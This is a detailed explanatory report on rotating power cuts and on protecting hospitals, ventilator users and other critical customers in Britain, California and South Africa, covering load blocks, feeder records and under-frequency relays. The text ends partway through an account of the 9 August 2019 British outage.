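Most portable home ventilators have an internal battery. Manufacturers' figures for battery life at typical settings range from about three hours for the Philips Trilogy 100, an older model, to about eight for the ResMed Astral. Battery age and higher breathing pressures reduce these times. A bedside oxygen concentrator usually has no battery, and it uses more power because its compressor runs continuously. Smaller portable concentrators have batteries but generally supply less oxygen.

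Some British network companies now provide batteries. SSEN, which covers central southern England and the north of Scotland, began sending out 20,000 free packs in 2026, each holding 1,024 watt-hours. It chooses recipients by their needs and how often their area loses power, and tells them to check with a medical device's manufacturer before connecting it.

Suppose someone has one of these packs and a concentrator that draws 350 watts, a plausible figure for a bedside model, and the manufacturer has approved the connection. If conversion to mains voltage wastes 15% of the energy, about 870 watt-hours remain.

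- The pack runs the concentrator for 870 ÷ 350, or about 2.5 hours.
- A nominal British rota cut lasts three hours, so the pack runs out half an hour early.
- At higher levels of disconnection, restoration can be up to an hour late, which makes the gap an hour and a half.
- Covering the full four hours would take about 1,650 watt-hours of storage, or two packs.

An oxygen cylinder, which needs no electricity, could fill the gap. The person would also have to recharge the packs before the next cut, and cuts were expected once or twice a day, according to Staffordshire's briefing. Packs last much longer with equipment that uses less power. Those that UK Power Networks lends can run a standard feeding pump for more than 17 hours. Home dialysis is harder to back up because it also needs water.

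UK Power Networks designed its battery loans for faults, and they are poorly suited to rotating cuts. Staff deliver a battery if a cut lasts, or may last, more than four hours, so a nominal three-hour cut would not qualify. Each of the rota's 18 load blocks would contain more than 6,000 of the company's medically dependent customers. Even if the threshold were lowered, staff could not reach them all in three hours and then start again with the next block. Putting batteries in homes beforehand, as SSEN does, is much more practical.

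The Energy Networks Association says in *How planned emergency power cuts would work* that medically dependent customers often have backup for several hours. The New Orleans visits are a reason not to rely on this. Controller designers should treat home backup as unknown unless someone has tested it with the actual equipment.

### Deaths in long blackouts

The best-known study of deaths in a blackout covers New York City, which lost power on 14 August 2003 along with much of the north-eastern United States. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) compared the city's deaths during the blackout with the number expected from a statistical model that accounted for factors such as temperature and season. They estimated about 90 excess deaths. Deaths from disease rose by 25% (plausible range 12% to 41%), and accidental deaths more than doubled.

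The study also tested whether the blackout had mainly killed people who would have died within days anyway. If so, deaths should have fallen below normal soon afterwards, but they stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August. The Iberian blackout of 2025 looks different, since Spain's excess deaths were no longer clear over the full week.

City-wide death counts do not show how many of the dead used medical equipment. The blackout also stopped lifts, trains and air conditioning in hot weather, and any of these failures could have contributed to the deaths. *Effect of the August 2003 Blackout on the New York City Healthcare Delivery System* (Prezant and colleagues, 2005) provides more direct evidence, tracing part of the surge in ambulance calls and emergency visits to breathing equipment that had failed at home.

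These results and the deaths in Texas in 2021 are strong reasons to provide backup for long outages, but they cannot be scaled down to a three-hour cut. Harm to someone on a ventilator probably stays low until the battery runs out and then rises steeply, so dividing the deaths from a day-long blackout by eight would not give a meaningful estimate. For the same reason, two three-hour cuts with time to recharge between them could be much safer for that person than one six-hour cut.

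### Sparing single homes with smart meters

Many smart meters contain a remote-controlled switch, so an operator could in principle leave a feeder live, switch off the unprotected homes one by one and keep a ventilator user's home on. Supplying the protected homes would take little power. If each of UK Power Networks' 120,000 dependent customers used one kilowatt, together they would need 120 megawatts, less than 1% of the company's 13-gigawatt peak.

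The hard part is doing this reliably. On the feeder with 1,000 connections and 14 dependent customers, the operator would need to send 986 commands instead of opening one circuit breaker. If 5% of them failed, 49 other customers would keep their power, and the operator could make up the difference elsewhere. Failures to reconnect are worse. If 1% of the meters did not switch back on, about ten homes would still have no power after the cut ended, while the feeder would look healthy to the control room.

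Some customers, including those with older meters and many large businesses, have no switch to operate. Another obstacle in Britain is that the energy supplier operates the switch in a smart meter, while the network operator carries out load shedding. The homes on one feeder may have a dozen different suppliers, which would all have to act on the same schedule. Shared control cannot be the whole explanation, because distributors in Victoria installed smart meters in nearly every home, and one of them, Powercor, still considers it unlikely that it could spare individual customers.

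Anyone who broke into a system that can switch off a million homes could cause the kind of emergency the system is meant to manage. Limiting how many meters can receive a switch-off command at once reduces that danger, but it would also slow down a genuine rota of power cuts.

With eight hours' warning, a utility might be able to load the schedule into the meters and confirm that each had received it. A trial on a few feeders would be sensible, starting with customers whose doctors have confirmed that a power cut would endanger their lives. Spared homes would still need batteries, because they would lose power whenever a fault or an automatic relay disconnected the whole feeder.

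## Matching protected customers to circuits and switches

Listing a hospital as protected has no effect until someone identifies which circuit breaker would cut it off. Each breaker usually controls a whole feeder, so utilities classify feeders as well as customers. Bluebonnet Electric Cooperative in Texas sorts its feeders into three groups: those with critical load, those reserved for automatic under-frequency shedding, and those that take part in rotating outages. To put a feeder in the right group, a utility has to trace every protected customer through its records from name to meter, transformer, feeder and breaker, and any of those links can be out of date.

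### From a name to a breaker

The protected list under ESEC gives each site's name, address, business activity and tier, but these details don't identify its connections to the network. A large hospital may have several meters, and its account may be registered to a finance office elsewhere. If the hospital opens a new intensive care unit with a separate connection, the unit has no protection, even though the existing record is still correct for the old building. A safer list would include the reference number of every supply point and what each one supplies.

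Records can also contradict each other. In early 2001, some Californian hospitals and prisons were exempt from rotating outages but had also joined programmes that gave them cheaper power for agreeing to interruptions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) wanted utilities to check that these customers could meet their essential needs while interrupted, for example through a sworn statement about their backup generation. Software that merges the lists of exempt and interruptible customers needs a rule for sites on both, such as exempting them from rotating cuts but still calling on them for the reductions they agreed to make.

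The next link runs from the meter to the transformer that lowers the voltage for a building or street. Errors in this record can go unnoticed for years because the customer's bill is the same whichever transformer supplies the power. A repair crew might move a clinic's cable to the neighbouring transformer and forget to update the map. Usually both transformers are on the same feeder and the mistake does no harm, but at the boundary between two feeders, the map will place the clinic in the wrong load block. Smart meters can partly check the map because meters on the same transformer tend to record the same voltage dips.

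The link from transformer to feeder is harder to keep up to date because engineers change it on purpose. Suppose a hospital normally takes its power from feeder A. The far end of A connects to feeder B, which starts at another substation, through a switch that normally stays open. When a cable fails near the start of A, engineers isolate the damaged section and close the switch so that B supplies the hospital. They may leave the network like that for weeks. If a shortage comes in the meantime and the control room works from the normal layout, it will spare what is left of A and cut off B when B's turn comes, along with the hospital. Outdated records can also spare ordinary customers whom engineers have moved onto a protected feeder, so the cut saves less than planned.

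A second supply does not always help. Some hospitals are connected to a second feeder and switch to it automatically when the first fails. If both feeders are in the same load block, the hospital loses both when that block is disconnected. If only the main feeder is exempt from disconnection, a fault there moves the hospital onto a feeder that is due for disconnection.

Finally, the record has to match each feeder to the right breaker, and show whether that breaker has an under-frequency relay and how quickly someone can open it. In 2001 California's utilities could open some breakers remotely but had to send staff to substations to open others, and the state's grid operator might give only ten minutes' notice of mandatory cuts. PG&E had used both kinds in three rounds of rotating outages, and reported sending staff out early enough to carry out its orders. CPUC staff wanted it to keep people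 at every affected substation around the clock once a shortage looked likely. PG&E objected that this could take thousands of hours of work. A controller should not count a feeder towards a cut due in ten minutes if staff need an hour to reach its breaker.

Software can check much of this just before a cut. It can use the current switch positions to trace every meter supplied through the breaker it is about to open, and stop if it finds a protected site. This would catch the hospital on feeder B. A hard constraint that only forbids opening a list of protected breakers would miss it, because the hospital is now supplied through a breaker that is not on the list. The check still depends on crews reporting the switches they operate by hand, and it cannot find a site whose supply point nobody recorded. Planned maintenance is an easy time to look for such errors, because when utilities switch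 off a feeder for repairs, they can compare the meters that lose power with the ones on the map.

### How many customers one hospital shelters

Even with perfect records, protecting a feeder usually keeps the supply on for many more customers than the list was meant to protect. In early 2001, fewer than 1,700 of PG&E's customers counted as essential, but about 2.0 million were on exempt feeders, which California's regulator, the CPUC, calls circuits. That is nearly 1,200 customers for each essential one. PG&E estimated that the utilities in the proceeding had about 5,000 essential customers across the state. The CPUC applied PG&E's ratio to all of them and estimated that over 5.8 million non-essential customers escaped rotating outages because they shared a circuit with an essential customer. The statewide figure is rough, since the other utilities' circuits may have been quite different.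 The CPUC expected that including these customers in the rotation would add thousands of megawatts to it.

The number of protected sites is a poor guide to how much load leaves the rotation, because sites often share feeders. PG&E found nursing facilities on about 320 circuits, but about 190 of those already served another essential customer, so protecting the facilities removed only 130 more from the rotation. The overlap was larger at Southern California Edison, where about 240 of 303 circuits were already exempt, according to the California Public Utilities Commission. Protecting the first site on a feeder can therefore remove a lot of load, but adding a second removes almost no more. If a hospital closes, its feeder may stay exempt because of one small nursing home, even though nobody has considered whether that home alone justifies the exemption.

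The Commission's rule that each utility keep at least 40% of its load available for rotation was meant to protect the grid. If a utility has too few feeders left to cut, its planned outages may not save enough power. Frequency could then fall far enough to trigger automatic shedding, and the whole system could fail. The Commission also wanted to stay well above 40%, partly so that it could protect more customers later, such as urban railways.

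PG&E could exempt few more circuits once nursing facilities were exempt. That exemption removed 1,150 megawatts, or 5.8% of its load, so each percentage point equaled about 200 megawatts. At 40.6%, PG&E was about 120 megawatts above the 40% floor. The 130 exempted circuits averaged nearly 9 megawatts each, so exempting another 14 like them would have taken the company below the floor.

### Four ways to reduce associated load

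A network operator can build a separate feeder for a site, add switches to the existing one, rely on the site's own generator, or refuse to protect the site if that would also mean protecting too much other load. Who bears the costs depends on which option the operator chooses.

| Remedy | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete feeder | $500,000 to $1 million per circuit, by PG&E's 2001 estimate | The site in Britain; the utility in California, within a budget set by the regulator |
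| Switches that split a feeder | Varies; California's utilities could limit their studies to projects of up to $500,000 | The utility in California, from the same budget |
| Standby generation | Varies with the site's load, plus maintenance and fuel | Usually the site |
| Limit on associated load | No construction | Sites that fail the test, which go without protection or pay for a feeder or generator |

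The cleanest solution is a discrete feeder, which the UK Government defines as a high-voltage circuit that connects only one site to the operator's network. The operator must also be able to switch off the other circuits at that connection point while leaving this one on. A private cable therefore does not qualify if it starts from a busbar (the shared conductor in a substation) that the operator can only switch off as a whole.

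At PG&E's prices, discrete feeders for all of its essential customers would have cost between $850 million and $1.7 billion, less any savings at sites that already had their own feeders or could share one. The regulator let its staff approve cost-effective projects totaling up to $5 million each for PG&E and Southern California Edison, and $1 million for San Diego Gas & Electric. At $500,000 each, PG&E could have afforded ten feeders. If each had returned almost all of a 9-megawatt circuit to the rotation, the rotation pool would have grown by less than half a percentage point.

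Splitting a feeder can be cheaper, depending on where the hospital is. Suppose a line carries 9 megawatts, of which the hospital uses 2. If the hospital is the first customer after the substation, engineers can put a remotely controlled switch just beyond it and cut off the other 7 megawatts while the hospital stays on. If the hospital is at the far end, its power passes all the other customers first, so a switch on the main line that cut them off would cut off the hospital too. Engineers would need a switch on each side branch, and customers connected directly to the main line would still stay on. PG&E therefore suggested splitting only a limited number of circuits, where an essential customer was close to a substation.

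The CPUC asked utilities to rank these projects by megawatts gained, completion date and cost, and to consider whether helping essential customers buy generators would be cheaper. A generator reduces associated load only if the operator is then willing to cut the site's feeder. Britain's generator test reduces associated load because it keeps the site's neighbours in the rotation. California had no such test for hospitals and nursing facilities, so buying a generator made them safer in an ordinary power cut but did not return any customers to the rotation.

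Of the four limits, Britain's places the smallest burden on the network. For sites without a discrete feeder, ESEC allows only a "marginal" amount of associated load. It gives no figure and lets the amount vary by tier, presumably so that protecting a major hospital can also protect more nearby customers than protecting a glassworks can. When an operator refers a disputed case to the energy department, it must include an estimate of the associated load, which is probably the most useful number in the process because it shows officials how much load they would have to exempt to protect one site.

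Software would need a threshold in megawatts for each tier. It should also count only the load that protecting the applicant would add to what stays on, given everyone already on the list. Otherwise a nursing home on an already exempt feeder would fail the test because of neighbours who will keep their power anyway.

### Whether shared feeders favour some neighbourhoods

Customers who share a circuit with a protected customer get a more secure supply without applying for it. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) pointed out that they also have less reason to save electricity before a shortage, because the cuts will not reach them. California's Office of Ratepayer Advocates objected in particular to sparing people who shared a circuit with a small hospital in a sparsely populated area. PG&E replied that remote circuits often have fewer customers than urban ones. The CPUC concluded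 that any unfairness might be worse in cities, and refused to set a stricter test for rural hospitals.

Whether customers keep their power can also depend on network equipment. San Diego Gas & Electric had planned its rotating outages almost entirely around circuits it could switch remotely, so customers on manually operated circuits mostly kept their power. It said it would try to add manual circuits in proportion for summer 2001, although they were slower and more expensive to use. California also exempted areas served by networks, typically city centres where several feeders supply the same mesh of cables, so opening one feeder cuts off nobody. British operators may avoid disconnecting an area whose small generators send significant power into the grid, so places with many solar panels could keep their power on a sunny day.

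It is harder to tell whether richer or poorer neighbourhoods benefit more. The arguments in California do not settle the question, because they were about the number of customers and the type of circuit. A big hospital can shelter its neighbours in a poor inner-city district or in a prosperous suburb.

British data that could help to answer this are published in National Grid Electricity Distribution's *Rota Load Disconnection*, which gives the load block for each postcode and the number of customers in it. The letter V marks customers exempt from rotating cuts, either as protected sites or as associated load. A researcher could match the V postcodes to official measures of deprivation and compare the share of customers spared in poorer and richer areas. The comparison should be between areas in the same town, since a national one might mostly reflect the difference between city and countryside.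 Because V covers both groups, the researcher would also need to remove the protected sites to measure the effect on their neighbours.

### South Africa's hospitals, schools and police stations

In South Africa, the problem of associated load reached the courts. By 2023, demand exceeded the supply available to Eskom, the state-owned electricity company, by 4,000 to 6,000 megawatts at almost any time, and rotating cuts had become routine. Political parties, unions, doctors and others asked the North Gauteng High Court to exempt certain public services from the cuts. The applicants in *United Democratic Movement and Others v Eskom Holdings SOC Ltd and Others* (May 2023) said that, as far as they could establish, only 93 public hospitals had no exemption.

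The court explained why Eskom could not simply exempt the rest. Eskom apparently granted exemptions on application unless they would endanger the grid or "embeddedness" made them impossible. An embedded hospital shares so much of the surrounding network that keeping its power on would mean keeping it on for a whole suburb or even a town, leaving too little load to cut.

The judges therefore let the Minister of Public Enterprises choose the method. They ordered the minister to take all reasonable steps within 60 days to keep public health facilities, public schools and police stations supplied during load shedding. The minister could seek exemptions where the network allowed them and provide generators or other sources elsewhere. The minister needed this flexibility because public schools are spread across almost every community, and exempting all their feeders would probably have left Eskom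 with very few to switch off in rotation.

The government said that every public hospital already had a generator. The applicants disputed this, but the North Gauteng High Court found that generators would not solve the problem even if every hospital had one. Many could not run all of a hospital's equipment, and they often ran out of diesel. Hospitals had to buy the fuel with money intended for salaries and medicines. The government also objected that it had not budgeted for alternative supplies. The court replied that the cost was small compared with the losses from load shedding, and that the lack of a budget did not excuse a breach of constitutional rights.

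The government never carried out that order, because it applied for permission to appeal, and the order lapsed when most of the applicants withdrew the rest of their case. In a second judgment on 1 December 2023, covering three related cases, the North Gauteng High Court made a similar order against the Minister of Electricity, to be carried out by 31 January 2024. Eskom feared that carrying it out could interfere with its duty to keep the grid stable. In *United Democratic Movement and Others v Eskom Holdings SOC Ltd* (2024), the court refused permission to appeal, saying that the minister could not make Eskom do anything unlawful. Eskom therefore still has to follow the grid codes when it sheds load, and if it cannot safely isolate an embedded hospital, the minister has to find the power elsewhere.

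The Supreme Court of Appeal then refused the government permission to appeal, according to an October announcement by ActionSA (2024), a political party involved in the litigation. But the court let Eskom appeal, the party's chairperson, Michael Beaumont, said in *ActionSA Will Fight Any Eskom Litigation That Overturns Landmark Loadshedding Judgement*, so the order could still be challenged.

Two months later the same court decided *Eskom Holdings Soc Ltd and Another v Sonae Arauco (Pty) Ltd* (2024), a separate dispute about an exemption from load shedding. Sonae Arauco, which makes wood panels, said its municipality had orally agreed to leave its factory out of the rota if the factory cut its consumption to 70% during load shedding. Eskom cut the factory's power anyway in 2023, because the municipality was not shedding as much load as the codes required. The court ruled for Eskom because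 the codes required such agreements to be written and verifiable, the factory did not meet the codes' thresholds, and Eskom had never been a party to the deal. Even a perfect record of the exemption in the municipality's controller would not have kept the factory on, because Eskom could also switch off its supply.

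## Planning and running rotating power cuts

A national control room cannot manage thousands of feeders one at a time, so British network operators disconnect them in groups. The Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC), which ministers have to invoke, uses the same groups as the Demand Control Rotation Protocol, which covers shorter shortages. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) can start the protocol without emergency powers. Ofgem approved it in July 2026, and it took effect on 13 August.

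### The 18 load blocks

The load blocks are lettered A to U, without F, I and O, and each is meant to hold 5% of a network operator's demand. The remaining 10% has to cover protected sites and their associated load, meaning neighbours who stay on with a protected site, because these neighbours do not belong to any block. According to Ofgem (2026), customers can find their block letter on their electricity bill, which makes it easier to announce cuts to the public.

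The 5% is nominal, because the Grid Code, the rulebook for using the transmission network, allows a block to be between 4% and 6%. According to NESO's *Code Administrator Meeting Summary* (2026), the drafters clarified in May 2026 that this meant a share of the local operator's own demand, not the whole network's. An order to cut four blocks could therefore remove between 16% and 24% of an operator's demand. Actual load also changes with the hour and the weather, so a controller should add up the measured load on each block just before a cut instead of assuming 5%.

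### The low-level and variable plans

ESEC has two rota plans. Both use nominal three-hour periods, eight to a day, with the first starting at 00:30.

The low-level plan is for shortages of a few hours, typically at the morning or evening peak, and the UK Government expects to use it in most cases. Operators cut the blocks in alphabetical order and resume where they left off, so if K was the last block cut in one emergency, the next emergency starts with L. If a cold spell meant cutting one block every morning and another every evening, each customer would lose power once in nine days. The rotation depends on someone keeping a record of the last block cut, perhaps for years. Scheduling software that restarted at A each time would put most of the cuts on customers with early letters.

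The variable plan is for shortages that last around the clock. It has 18 levels, and the level is the number of blocks that are off at any one time. At Level 3, about 15% of demand is off, and the published timetable treats block A as follows:

| Day | Periods when block A is off | Hours off |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 00:30–03:30, 06:30–09:30, 12:30–15:30 | 9 |
| Tuesday | 18:30–21:30 | 3 |
| Wednesday | 03:30–06:30, 09:30–12:30, 15:30–18:30 | 9 |
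| Thursday to Saturday | None | 0 |
| Sunday | 00:30–03:30 | 3 |

Block L has its cuts from Thursday to Saturday instead, plus one on Sunday. The plan deliberately concentrates each block's cuts on three days, although ESEC gives no reason. This probably lets a business in block A work normally for the second half of the week. But on Mondays and Wednesdays customers get only three hours of power between cuts, which may be too short to recharge a battery for medical equipment.

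Changing from one set of blocks to the next can take up to an hour at Level 9, when operators may have to disconnect nine blocks and reconnect the other nine. They stagger the switching because a sudden swing in demand could upset the balance that the cuts are meant to maintain.

### From warning to restoration

Suppose that at 09:00 on a cold, still January day, NESO forecasts that supply will be 10% short from 17:00 to 20:00. That is just enough warning for the rotation protocol. NESO sends network operators a first notice to prepare, and they start rearranging their networks. They must have eight blocks ready within eight hours and 14 within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable.

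NESO also sends draft schedules for guidance, then a final one that serves as the switching instruction. It issues a second notice to tell operators to carry out the final schedule. The first two blocks in the sequence lose power at 17:00 and get it back at about 20:00. NESO ends the rotation with a third notice, although operators may need longer to return their networks to the normal layout.

The remaining four blocks stay out of this rotation. These "fast load blocks" need no rearrangement, so if a power station failed at 18:00, NESO could order up to another 20% of demand off within minutes. Keeping them in reserve makes cuts more frequent for everyone else. In a longer shortage of 10%, two of the 14 rotating blocks would be off at any time, so each customer in the rotation would be off 14% of the time, compared with 11% if all 18 blocks took turns. Customers in the fast blocks are spared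 the short rotations but could lose power without warning.

If the shortage looks likely to last for days, ministers can take over by issuing a direction under the Electricity Act 1989. They can also seek wider powers under the Energy Act 1976, which require an Order in Council. Network operators then have up to 24 hours to get their ESEC procedures ready, and the protocol can run in the meantime. Since both procedures use the same blocks, nobody has to regroup customers halfway through an emergency. From then on, each day follows a timetable:

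| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | NESO advises the energy department which rota plan it needs for the 24 hours from 00:30 |
| 15:00 | The department confirms an indicative plan |
| 17:30 | NESO trims the cuts where it can and sends detailed schedules to network operators |
| 00:30 | The first three-hour period begins |

The government may publish the indicative plan up to a week ahead and update it daily. NESO can change the plan at any time, so hospitals and care workers should treat the published times as a forecast.

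As supply recovers, ministers may issue further directions on the cuts. The energy department formally ends the emergency only when supply is fully restored and stable. If the grid collapses before then, operators abandon the rota and follow the Grid Code's restart procedures.

It is unclear how well the protocol would work in an emergency. NESO's *Final Modification Report GC0176* (2026) traces the protocol to fears about tight supplies in 2022 and says that the full text will stay confidential for security reasons, with only a summary published. One consultation respondent asked whether the industry should test the protocol. A working group member replied that an annual gas emergency exercise and regular communications tests were enough. Neither seems likely to show whether an operator can prepare eight blocks in eight hours and keep every hospital supplied. An exercise covering every step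 up to opening the breakers would be much better evidence.

### How the Grid Code came to allow protection

Until 2023, protected status applied only when ministers directed the cuts. National Grid's *Operating Code No. 6* (2018), the part of the Grid Code on reducing demand, stated that "no such protection can be given" when the control room ordered them. A hospital on the protected list could therefore still lose power in an ordinary short-notice cut. Operators had to start disconnecting within two minutes of an instruction and finish within five. They were allowed, but not required, to swap the customers they had cut for others later, as long as the total reduction stayed the same.

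A government review in 2023 concluded that protection was worthwhile in these cuts too, and Ofgem then approved two amendments. From 2 October, *Grid Code GC0161* (2023) removed the ban on protection in cuts of up to 20% of an operator's demand. From 15 December, *Grid Code GC0162* (2023) did the same for cuts of between 20% and 40%.

The larger cuts needed a separate amendment because of the five-minute deadline. National Grid ESO, which ran the control room before NESO, explained in its *Final Modification Report GC0162* (2023) that operators could not use the ESEC blocks that quickly, so they could not spare protected sites. The December text in *The Serviced Grid Code* (National Grid ESO, 2023) kept the five-minute limit for the first 20% but allowed up to five more minutes for each additional block, so a 40% cut could take up to 25 minutes.

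National Grid ESO argued that cutting demand more slowly in an emergency would help keep the system secure, since cuts of this size normally came with a warning by 16:00 the day before and demand that falls in steps is easier to manage than one large drop. Ofgem agreed, and also accepted a low risk that the new blocks would overlap with circuits reserved for automatic shedding.

Both amendments offered protection only where "technically feasible" and said it could not be guaranteed. Some members of the working group asked whether a network company would be at risk if it disconnected a protected site, and the group decided that this wording was a sufficient safeguard. A short-notice cut could therefore still turn off the hospital's power without anyone breaking a rule.

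Several network companies said in the discussions that their systems could not cancel a disconnection once it was under way. Software therefore has to check for protected sites before it sends the first command, because it may not be able to stop the sequence if it finds one later. Operators also could not carry out two instructions at once, so if a second arrived early, they would finish the first before starting it.

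The 2026 protocol changed the arrangements for large cuts again. NESO is now meant to use the rotation protocol whenever it needs to cut demand by more than 20%. This leaves a gap if a shortage larger than 20% comes with less than eight hours' warning. Network operators told NESO that they would do their best in that case but could not promise the extra reduction. Protection is probably weakest then, since operators would be improvising.

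### How long each customer is off

The burden of a rota depends on two numbers, the size of the cut and the size of the rotation pool. Suppose a utility has to keep *C* megawatts off for *T* hours, and its rotation pool is *P* megawatts. In total it has to withhold *C* × *T* megawatt-hours. If it shares this equally across the pool, each customer is off for *C* × *T* ÷ *P* hours out of *T*, so:

share of time off = required cut ÷ rotation pool

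A utility with 1,000 MW of demand might have 400 MW on protected feeders, including associated load, and reserve another 250 MW for automatic under-frequency relays. That leaves 350 MW for rotating cuts, which it could divide into seven blocks of 50 MW.

| Required cut | Blocks off at once | Share of time off | Hours off per day | Hours on between three-hour cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 2 of 7 | 29% | 6.9 | 7.5 |
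| 200 MW | 4 of 7 | 57% | 13.7 | 2.25 |
| 350 MW | 7 of 7 | 100% | 24 | None |

A cut of 200 MW is only a fifth of the utility's demand, but it leaves customers in the pool without power for more than half the day. A cut of 350 MW disconnects every customer in the pool, so the rotation stops and the same customers stay off until supply improves, as happened in Austin, Texas, in February 2021. For any larger cut, the utility has to disconnect feeders it had reserved for the relays or for protected customers.

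Each addition to the protected list increases the time other customers spend without power, and the increase is larger when the shortage is worse. If the utility protected another 50 MW, the pool would shrink to 300 MW. The remaining customers would then be off 33% of the time in a 100 MW cut, up from 29%, and 67% in a 200 MW cut, up from 57%. The utility could no longer make a 350 MW cut from the pool.

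Savings on protected feeders reduce the time other customers spend disconnected. If everyone on protected feeders used 10% less, the utility would need to disconnect 160 MW instead of 200 MW, and customers in the pool would be off 46% of the time. This is a good argument for ESEC's rule that protected sites reduce their consumption. It is also an argument for asking their neighbours to do the same, since associated load is often most of the load on a protected feeder.

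The formula probably understates the time off. Heaters and fridges that have been off for three hours start together when the power returns, so a reconnected block can draw more than it did before the cut. Disconnecting a block also disconnects its embedded generation, which reduces the saving. Several members of National Grid ESO's working group thought that disconnecting a block could even increase demand on the national grid, especially between April and September. A planner should leave a margin for both effects, particularly when most of the pool is already off.

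### When protected sites cannot all be supplied

ESEC has a procedure for shortages too severe to manage by rotating cuts among the unprotected blocks, but it leaves the hardest choices to be made during the emergency. The energy department's emergency team advises the minister according to the circumstances. Operators keep using the ordinary load blocks for as long as possible, partly because the UK Government considers it impractical to enforce legal limits on household use. If there is still too little power after protected sites have cut their consumption, each network operator decides which protected sites in its area to supply.

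Operators must give priority to preserving life and preventing disasters, and must also allow for the electricity industry's own needs, especially for generation and nuclear safety. If a site's protection is at risk, they must give the site as much notice as possible.

The code does not make clear when this stage begins. At Level 18 of the variable plan, every unprotected customer is off all day and only the protected tenth of demand is still supplied. Taken literally, "for as long as possible" could mean that every home in a region loses power before a protected glassworks does. ESEC also states that equal sharing may become impossible in a severe shortage, so ministers could presumably decide to stop well before Level 18. A designer who made the protected list a hard constraint would be choosing the literal reading, perhaps without noticing.

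Choosing between protected sites is harder still. Suppose an operator has 9 MW left. It could supply one feeder shared by a hospital using 2 MW and neighbours using 7 MW, or four separate 2 MW feeders serving an ambulance control room, a water treatment works, a large care home and a blood-processing centre. Ranking by tier would favour the hospital, but supplying the four smaller feeders would probably save more lives if the hospital's generator has fuel for another ten hours and the water works has no generator. Six hours later, with the hospital's fuel running low, the better choice might be different.

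Some discretion is therefore necessary. ESEC notes that the needs of protected sites may vary by the hour in an extreme situation, and a ranking fixed years in advance cannot account for fuel levels at the time of a cut. A clear rule can also be a bad one, as the Grid Code's old ban on protection was, because it allowed operators to cut off intensive care units.

The British version still has two weaknesses. The first is that operators may lack the information they need to use their discretion well. ESEC does not require the protected list to show how long a site's generator can run, how many patients depend on it or how much associated load is on its feeder. A control room engineer would have to find this out by telephone during an emergency.

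The other weakness is that each operator decides for its own area, so two similar hospitals on either side of a boundary could be treated differently. ESEC has no common method for comparing a threat to life at one site with the risk of a disaster at another. Operators must report to the energy department at least daily, but the code does not specifically require them to record why they supplied one protected site and not another.

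Operators could fix both problems without giving up the discretion. They could agree a provisional priority order with health and water authorities in advance, based on how long each site can manage without mains power and how many megawatts it uses. During an emergency, sites would report their remaining fuel, and operators would update the order. A named person could depart from it if they recorded the reason. Software could do the calculations and keep the list up to date, but a person who could call the hospital first would still decide whether to disconnect it.

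## Automatic disconnection when grid frequency falls

When a power station fails suddenly, grid frequency can fall within seconds to the level at which relays start disconnecting customers, leaving no time to warn hospitals first. Relays in Britain did this on 9 August 2019, for the first time in more than a decade. About 1.15 million customers lost power, including two hospitals and an airport.

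### Nine stages of disconnection

British network operators must install under-frequency relays that operate in nine stages, each at a lower frequency than the one before. The settings below come from *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee (E3C), through which government, the regulator and industry plan for emergencies.

| Stage | Frequency (Hz) | Demand cut, England and Wales | Demand cut, southern Scotland | Demand cut, northern Scotland |
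|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.80 | 5% | – | – |
| 2 | 48.75 | 5% | – | – |
| 3 | 48.70 | 10% | – | – |
| 4 | 48.60 | 7.5% | – | 10% |
| 5 | 48.50 | 7.5% | 10% | – |
| 6 | 48.40 | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 48.20 | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 48.00 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 47.80 | 5% | – | – |
| Total | | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Disconnecting demand in stages keeps the cut as small as possible. If disconnecting the first 5% stops the fall in frequency, all other customers stay connected. The percentages refer to winter peak demand, so the actual reduction depends on the season and the time of day. The Grid Code also allows each relay a small error in frequency and a short delay, which depends on when the operator installed the relay.

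Until 2007 the disconnection stages extended down to 47.0 Hz. The industry then moved them all into a one-hertz range, because the lower ones might have acted too late to save the grid. There is little margin below that range, because generators have to keep running for only 20 seconds at a time once frequency drops below 47.5 Hz, under the Grid Code rules in National Grid ESO's *Interim Report into the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection (LFDD)* (2019).

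### How fast frequency falls

Immediately after a loss of generation, frequency falls at this rate:

df/dt = f0·ΔP / (2·H·S)

- **df/dt** is the rate of fall, in hertz per second.
- **f0** is the normal frequency, 50 Hz in Britain.
- **ΔP** is the shortfall in power, in gigawatts (GW).
- **H** is the inertia constant, in seconds. It is how long the energy stored in the spinning rotors could supply the generators' full rated output.
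- **S** is the total rating of the rotating generators connected to the grid, in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), a unit close to the gigawatt.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid with 30 GVA of rotating generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 1 GW of generation. The rotors store 4 × 30 = 120 gigajoules, and supplying the missing gigawatt takes one gigajoule a second from them, or about 0.8% of the total. Because stored energy depends on the square of speed, the rotors slow by only about half that percentage, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. Frequency therefore falls at 50 × 1 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.2 Hz per second.

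If nothing slowed the fall, frequency would reach the first stage of relays in just under six seconds and the last stage about five seconds later. The first stage covers 5% of demand in England and Wales. If software delayed that stage by one second to check its feeders for hospitals, frequency would fall another 0.2 Hz and trigger the second, third and fourth stages, which would disconnect another 22.5% of demand. Engineers therefore have to protect hospitals in advance, by choosing which feeders get relays and at which stage.

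A real fall usually takes longer, because reserves respond and some motors use less power as frequency drops. On 9 August 2019, frequency took 76 seconds to reach the first stage of disconnection. The control room still had little useful warning, because frequency had started to recover before a failure sent it down again, only 18 seconds before the first disconnections.

### The power cut of 9 August 2019

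At 16:52:33 on Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Such strikes are common, and protective equipment cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds. But the grid still lost more than 1,130 MW of generation within about a second, according to Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

Most of the lost generation came from the Hornsea wind farm, where the turbine controllers reacted incorrectly to voltage fluctuations and two of the three units shut down. The manufacturer had already prepared a software update to fix the fault, and the wind farm's operator, Ørsted, had planned to install it the following week. At the Little Barford power station, speed sensors on the steam turbine gave conflicting readings, so the control system shut the turbine down. Pressure then built up in the steam pipes and forced the station's two gas turbines off as well.

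| Time after the lightning | What happened |
|---|---|
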